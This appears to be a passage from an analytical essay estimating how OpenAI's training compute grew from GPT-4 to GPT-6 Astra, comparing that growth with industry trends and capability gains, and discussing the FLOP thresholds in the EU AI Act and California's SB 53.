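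A simpler possibility is that OpenAI changed its training data. The test consists entirely of code, so a base model trained on more or better code would have a lower loss without improving as much at everything else. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the amount of code in the training mix. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. However, their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models.

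Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because the test set is small.

### Whether OpenAI was catching up

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong, objects that METR's analysis left out the most ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had far more chips than its earlier runs had needed. The break came at about the time OpenAI finished Spud, the base model of GPT-5.5, which Brockman had described as the product of two years of research. gw counts five to six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another large run of three to four months. He does not claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the explanation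 that others have to beat.

Part of his evidence is weaker than it looks. His claim of two years of failure relies on an unsourced report by Kourabi and Patel, and GPT-4.5 was a successful scale-up during that time. The improvement began with GPT-5.3, before GPT-5.5 came out, so Spud can't fully explain it.

Anthropic's figures offer some support for gw. If something had transformed pretraining everywhere, such as AI systems doing much of the research, Anthropic's loss should also have broken sharply from its trend. It fell from 0.313 to 0.279 between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026, it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year, even with an unreleased model as the endpoint. That is two to three times the earlier rate, compared with seven times for OpenAI. A larger speedup at OpenAI would be expected if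 it was recovering from a delay. But Anthropic's loss also fell faster than before, so catching up may not explain all of OpenAI's acceleration.

The numbers allow a rough test of whether ordinary progress is enough. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining used 1.9 times GPT-4.5's compute, as the 60-day estimate for Astra implies, and OpenAI's methods became 9 to 16 times as efficient in the two years between the runs. Effective compute then rose 17- to 30-fold. With the steeper slope from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, this lowers the loss by:

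0.038 × log₁₀(17) ≈ 0.05 to 0.038 × log₁₀(30) ≈ 0.06

This is about half of the actual drop of 0.115. For gw's explanation to cover the whole drop, each tenfold increase in effective compute must have lowered the loss by at least twice that slope. This could be true, since OpenAI was short of data for GPT-4.5 and had trouble with the run, so the model may have been worse than expected for its compute. Otherwise, OpenAI's methods improved faster than usual, or its new training data happened to suit the test.

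OpenAI's loss shows no sign yet of returning to a slower decline, as it soon should if the company was only catching up. The internal model from November already had a loss 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, a bigger drop than the whole improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

### Anthropic's disclosure about compute

Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude releases with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some of those models advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many had used far less and that people tend to overestimate the company's training compute. Kaplan attributed this to algorithmic progress, which he said had been the main cause of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a single training run, even if it did nothing to slow its own progress. It would still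 need enormous amounts of compute for experiments and generating data.

Anthropic has an interest in making this point. Several American laws use 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold for regulating frontier models, and since June 2026 the company has argued for lowering it to 10²⁵, 机器之心 reports. But Anthropic knows how much compute it used, and its many employees could easily recognize a false statement.

The disclosure makes Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 more believable. Epoch judged that OpenAI trained the model, its August 2025 flagship, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That may seem low for a leading model, but a year later a competitor was building better models within the same limit.

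Compute estimates based on benchmark scores come out too high when a developer's methods improve quickly. For OpenAI, this mainly affects the models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. If GPT-4o took less compute than the estimate based on its scores, the estimate for GPT-5 would also fall, because it assumes pretraining at GPT-4o's scale. GPT-4.5 would then have used even more compute relative to GPT-5.

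It gives much less reason to lower the hardware-based estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, because those estimates don't depend on how good the models were. For GPT-4.5, the compute estimate inferred from test results was lower than the hardware-based one.

Anthropic also didn't state how large the typical overestimate was or whose estimates it meant, so there is no correction factor to apply to OpenAI. The two companies may have made different choices. For GPT-6 Astra to have stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, its 100,000 GPUs would have had to finish pretraining in under 12 days at 40% utilization, which is very hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the training run as its largest ever.

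## What the sequence implies for extrapolating training compute

GPT-5 broke the growth trend in training compute for OpenAI's flagship models. When it came out, the industry's largest training runs were still growing at close to their old rate, and the best models kept improving about as fast as before. GPT-6 Astra very probably used more training compute than GPT-4.5, but only about a fifth of what it would have used if compute had grown 4.5× a year since GPT-4.

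### Record runs, flagships and abilities

The estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year describes the largest training runs across the industry. People often apply it to a single company's flagship models or treat it as a measure of how fast AI is improving. Compute for the industry's largest runs, compute for one company's flagship models, and AI capabilities can grow at different rates, as they did in 2025.

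The largest training runs stayed near a trend of 4.5× growth a year from GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁶ on the trend for that month. Grok 4 followed in July 2025, a month before GPT-5, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly three quarters of the trend value for July and ten times the median estimate for GPT-5.

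Most of the best models used much less training compute than the largest training runs. Epoch AI found that over two and a half years, most state-of-the-art models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used no more than three times GPT-4's compute, which amounts to growth of at most 1.55× a year. The compute of the largest runs grew 5× a year, or by a factor of 56 over the same period.

Epoch AI uses Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as its example of a very large model that wasn't among the best, but Grok 4 is a better one. Epoch's own list of large models gives Behemoth a preliminary figure of only 2.5 times GPT-4's compute. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it did not seem markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried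 to brute force their way to a result".

The finding about state-of-the-art models is a little circular, because Epoch AI inferred several of the compute figures from benchmark scores. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a better basis, because Epoch AI derived it from comments by Anthropic that suggested a training cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. The estimate is 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶. The top of that range is almost five times GPT-4's compute, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably, but not certainly, used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4.

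GPT-5 used 2.4 times GPT-4's training compute, which was ordinary for a leading model at the time. That amount looks odd mainly because OpenAI had released a much larger model, GPT-4.5, six months earlier.

### Testing growth of 4.5× a year

The trend's prediction for a model released t years after GPT-4 is:

predicted compute = 2.1 × 10²⁵ × 4.5^t

Here is how the three later models compare with it:

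| Model | Years after GPT-4 | Predicted at 4.5× (at 4× to 5×) | Estimated (range) | Estimate as a share of the 4.5× prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 1.96 | 4.0 × 10²⁶ (3.2–4.9 × 10²⁶) | 3 × 10²⁶ (1.5–4.6 × 10²⁶) | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 2.40 | 7.8 × 10²⁶ (5.9 × 10²⁶–1.0 × 10²⁷) | 5 × 10²⁵ (2 × 10²⁵–1.5 × 10²⁶) | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.47 | 3.9 × 10²⁷ (2.6–5.6 × 10²⁷) | 7.8 × 10²⁶ (3.5 × 10²⁶–1.0 × 10²⁷) | 20% |

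The GPT-4.5 figure is Nesov's and is slightly above the middle of the hardware estimate. The GPT-5 range is a rough 80% range from the bell-curve calculation. For Astra, the table assumes 90 days of pretraining on 100,000 GPUs, with 40 and 120 days as the ends of the range. It leaves out Astra's reinforcement learning, which might add 10²⁶.

The predicted training compute for GPT-4.5 falls within the model's estimated range, and observers in March 2025 had no good reason to think that growth in OpenAI's training compute had slowed.

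GPT-5's estimated training compute is one-sixteenth of what growth of 4× a year would have given, and even the top of the estimated range is only a quarter of that amount.

Astra also falls short of 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, although OpenAI called the run its largest ever. To reach that total at 40% utilization, 100,000 of its GPUs would have needed about 450 days, roughly the whole time between the arrival of the first racks at Abilene and the model's release. With 8-bit arithmetic, they would still have needed about 225 days, more than twice as long as OpenAI had if Astra's training could not start until GPT-5.5's finished.

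Training compute would have reached Astra's estimated level in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, if the trend had held. By this measure, OpenAI was about 13 months behind the trend in September 2026.

### How the last model decides the growth rate

The yearly growth rate since GPT-4 is the ratio of the two models' compute, raised to the power 1/t. It depends heavily on which model comes last:

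| Growth per year from GPT-4 to | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 2.7× | 3.9× | 4.8× |
| GPT-5 | 1.0× | 1.4× | 2.3× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.2× | 2.8× | 3.1× |

An analyst using the central estimates would have reported a nearly intact trend in March 2025 and almost no growth in August. The growth rate calculated from these four models depends as much on the starting point as on the endpoint. Compute grew about 16-fold in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, or 13× a year, but only 1.9× a year from GPT-4.5 to Astra.

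Fitting a line to all the models is usually better than joining two of them, but four models are too few for a precise estimate. A straight line through the logarithms of their central estimates gives growth of 2.5× a year, with a 90% interval from 0.7× to 9.7×, so the data don't rule out shrinking compute. Epoch AI's 2024 fit to OpenAI's flagship GPT models had the same problem. Leaving GPT-5 out of the four-model fit raises the growth estimate to 2.9× a year.

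Across the estimates, OpenAI's flagship training compute has grown by less than 4× a year since GPT-4. If Astra had 120 days of pretraining in 8-bit arithmetic, the rate would be 3.8×, even with 8-bit operations counted against GPT-4's 16-bit ones. An error in GPT-4's figure has a limited effect on the annual rate because the error is spread over three and a half years. The rate to Astra rises from 2.8× to 3.5× if GPT-4 used half as much compute as outsiders believe, and falls to 2.3× if it used twice as much. The rate would exceed 4× only if several estimates were wrong in the same direction.

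The conclusion that GPT-5 fell far below the trend is nearly as secure. Only one published calculation would change it. Nesov's scenario of a small model trained on far more text gives growth of 4.0× a year, but OpenAI's loss figures count against that scenario.

The comparison with GPT-4.5 is much less informative because the low and high estimates of its training compute imply growth of 2.7× and 4.8× a year, a range that includes both a clear slowdown and none.

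### Whether the record run has kept up

In November 2026, Epoch AI still put the growth of training compute at 5× a year, but that is an average since 2020, and one slow year hardly changes a six-year average. Individual runs since mid-2025 have fallen short of that rate. Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. Astra was probably larger, but by a factor of about 1.6, while growth at the trend rate would have produced a factor of nearly eight.

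Some developers may have done larger training runs than the largest known one, since most leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use. The hardware for a much larger run existed by late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilization, it could perform 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about 75 days.

Nesov had expected larger runs in 2026 than the public evidence now suggests. His *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* put the year's largest models at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, probably including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and possibly GPT-5.5. On December 5, after Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute, he lowered several of his estimates in a comment on backslashN's post. He now expects a large Anthropic pretraining run due to start in January 2027 to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic,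 down from 6 × 10²⁷ in 8-bit. A factor of two in that fourfold reduction comes from the number format, so he halved his estimate of chip time. The trend gives about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for January 2027.

Compute for the largest training runs therefore stayed close to its trend until mid-2025. No public estimate puts a later run on that trend, and it is unknown whether anyone has done one privately.

### A pause while post-training caught up

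According to Epoch AI, post-training gains that took little compute only delayed larger training runs. Transformer agrees, calling the delay "a pause, not a halt". The resulting forecast, that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, very probably came true.

Epoch AI also expected a return to the earlier trend of compute growth, "though perhaps not for long". This could mean a return to the old growth rate or to the old trend line, and the difference is large. The old trend line reaches 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP by September 2027. To match that, OpenAI would have to increase its training compute to 22 times Astra's within a year.

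Returning to the old growth rate is easier. If the 400,000 GPUs Huang said were coming next are the same kind as Astra's, a 90-day run on the combined 500,000 would perform about 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times Astra's estimated compute. If OpenAI did such a run by September 2027, its flagship compute would be growing at the old rate again but would remain about a year behind the old trend. However, OpenAI may not intend to use all those chips for a single run, and it needs many of them to serve customers.

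Epoch AI's Josh You was more cautious about timing, estimating in the Transformer article that no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would appear until 2027. Astra would have needed about 116 days of pretraining to prove him wrong, which is possible but near the top of its range.

### A lasting slowdown

Another possibility is that the old growth rate has ended because developers are running out of ways to sustain it. Some evidence from 2026 supports this, most clearly the length of training runs.

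Between GPT-4 and Astra, OpenAI went from about 25,000 chips to about 100,000, and each new chip had eight times the peak speed of an old one. Over three and a half years, the number of chips grew by 1.5× a year and their speed by 1.8×, a combined rate slightly higher than Epoch AI had found for the industry as a whole. OpenAI apparently did not train for much longer. If training time had grown at the industry's rate of 1.53× a year, GPT-4's 90 days would have become 13 months by September 2026, but the dates probably allow only about 100 days of training for Astra.

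Epoch AI had expected this part of the growth to stop. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that frontier developers would reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Without the third of the growth that longer runs had supplied, 4.5× a year becomes:

4.5^(2/3) ≈ 2.7× a year

That is almost exactly OpenAI's rate from GPT-4 to Astra. The close match is partly luck, given the uncertainty about Astra, but it makes 2.7× a more natural starting point for a forecast than 4.5×.

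Developers may not be able to make up the difference for long by adding chips faster. According to Epoch AI's November figures, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by 2.5× a year, down from about 6× in 2023. Training runs that grow by 5× a year therefore need twice as large a share of new chips every year. There was still room for this when OpenAI was preparing Astra. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 100% in about three years. OpenAI could also use a larger share of its own chips for one run, but that is limited by how many it has. Money is a similar constraint, since Epoch AI finds that training costs rise by 3.5× a year.

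Data limits come later in Nesov's projection. He expects the largest run to grow from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028, or 3.9× a year, and then to 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031, or 2.2× a year. He estimates that the 2028 model would have less than a quarter of the text it ideally needs, and the 2031 model a fifteenth. These figures predate his December revision, which lowers the starting point but does not directly address the growth rate after 2026.

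Astra is not enough to show whether growth has slowed for good. If growth resumes at 4.5× a year, a flagship released in September 2027 would use about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 2.7× a year, it would use about 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These figures differ by a factor of 1.7, and outside estimates of OpenAI's training compute are rarely precise enough to distinguish them. Telling the two growth rates apart would take two or three more flagships or a disclosure from OpenAI.

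### Trouble at one company

Kourabi and Patel attribute the drop to OpenAI's problems with pretraining, and gw, the LessWrong writer who criticized METR's analysis, builds on their report. If they are right, GPT-5 has little to do with the industry's trend. OpenAI's competitors would probably have kept scaling up in the meantime, and OpenAI would probably have improved suddenly once it fixed the problems.

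OpenAI's pretraining loss fell suddenly in 2026, and xAI kept scaling up in 2025. Epoch AI's belief that GPT-4.5 was an attempt at "GPT-5" also fits, since it implies that OpenAI had planned a larger flagship and did not get the model it wanted.

Trouble with pretraining at OpenAI is a poor explanation of why leading models in general stayed small, because Anthropic made much the same choice and nobody has reported that it had such trouble. Anthropic's best models also stayed within a few times GPT-4's compute until at least early 2025, and most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Better methods and post-training can explain both companies' choices, since they improved models with little additional compute. Trouble at OpenAI may still have added to the delay.

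Of the three accounts, Epoch AI's has the best record because it included a testable forecast that proved correct. That doesn't rule out slower growth from now on. A company could resume larger runs after a pause but be able to scale them up only two- or threefold a year.

### Capability did not follow compute

GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, although training compute increased far less. Epoch AI compared the two steps on benchmarks that were widely cited at the time and on which the earlier model had struggled, and found dramatic gains in both cases.

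Epoch AI had to use different benchmarks to compare GPT-3 with GPT-4 and GPT-4 with GPT-5, because most tests on which GPT-3 could score at all were too easy by 2025. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 93% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, a programming test. For three benchmarks, Epoch AI had no results for the original GPT-4 and used later versions, in one case GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. These substitutions make the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look smaller than it was.

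The choice of benchmarks is a more serious weakness. A test on which the older model does badly leaves the newer one plenty of room to improve, so both steps were likely to look large. Epoch AI calls the approach naive and the selection subjective. The comparison shows that GPT-5 was a big improvement, but it would not have revealed a moderate slowdown.

METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem because it uses one scale for all models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time:

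| Step | Time between releases | Training compute | Time horizon | Growth of the time horizon per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 2.8 years | 67× | 36× | 3.6× |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 2.4 years | 2.4× | 25× | 3.8× |

The second gain was smaller in total but took less time, so the yearly rates are nearly equal. Someone forecasting ability from training compute would have expected very little improvement from GPT-5.

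The return to larger runs did not produce an obvious jump either. Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave Astra 166 points in September 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra's four-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol equals about three and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 remained ahead in software engineering.

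Progress may even have sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 25-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 equals a doubling about every six months. The two numbers are only loosely comparable because METR had moved to new and harder tasks, but they show no sign of a slowdown that matches the one in OpenAI's training compute.

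Compute still matters for capability, but a forecast also has to account for experiments and better methods, which the final training run's FLOP count does not include.

### Laws that use compute thresholds

Legislators have used training compute to decide which models to regulate, because a developer can calculate it before a model exists. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer then has additional duties. California's SB 53, a law on transparency from 2025, has a threshold of 10²⁶. By the central estimates, GPT-5 falls between the two:

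| Model | Estimated FLOP | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 × 10²⁶ | yes | very probably |
| GPT-5 | 5 × 10²⁵ | almost certainly | probably not |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes |

So GPT-4.5 would probably be above the Californian threshold, and GPT-5, the more capable model that OpenAI gave to hundreds of millions of people, would be below it. OpenAI would still have some duties under SB 53, because these apply to companies that have trained any model above the threshold, and GPT-4.5 and Astra would be enough for that. But OpenAI would not have to publish the report required for a new frontier model when it releases a model like GPT-5.

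GPT-5 is close enough to SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that whether it crosses can depend on which compute the law counts. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. Assuming pretraining used 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-5 stays below the threshold if RL used the same amount, and just exceeds it if RL used twice as much. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. GPT-5 passes the EU threshold without it, but the same rule in California could push a borderline model over the state's threshold. Neither law counts the experiments that take up most of a developer's R&D compute. Epoch AI expected the EU not to treat modified versions of a large model as separate models unless the modifications significantly change its risks.

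The two thresholds cover very different numbers of models. In 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had reached 10²⁵ FLOP. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10²⁶, and Epoch AI marked the Claude Opus 4 estimate as speculative. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, below California's threshold, because that estimate relies on benchmark scores. Outsiders can disagree about which models a law covers, so regulators depend on the developers' own figures. Epoch AI projected from past trends that about 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The projection now looks high, at least for 2027, if a leading developer can train most of its models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

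A fixed threshold also weakens as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The LessWrong writer backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because dangerous models might soon need less compute than anyone monitors. Nesov replied that this depends on where the dangerous abilities begin. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the methods of 2026 are three times as efficient, another developer would still need 10²⁶ to match it. After another threefold gain, the developer would need only 3 × 10²⁵.

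Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and called its threshold "an acceptable starting point". In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a lower threshold for federal law. The rules would apply to models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would cover GPT-5 by a wide margin.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden smaller developers and help the largest ones. He puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His number is close to the upper estimate for Astra but at least ten times too high for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, some of which were among the best available. A threshold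 near 10²⁷ FLOP would not have covered those models or GPT-5. The revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's June proposal would exempt most of the small companies Sacks is concerned about.

Anthropic (2026) wrote in the framework accompanying its proposal that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make more sense. Such a threshold would rightly treat GPT-5 as more significant than GPT-4.5, because GPT-5 is more capable. But it would need reliable tests, and Kinniment and colleagues report that the newest models' capabilities are getting harder to measure.
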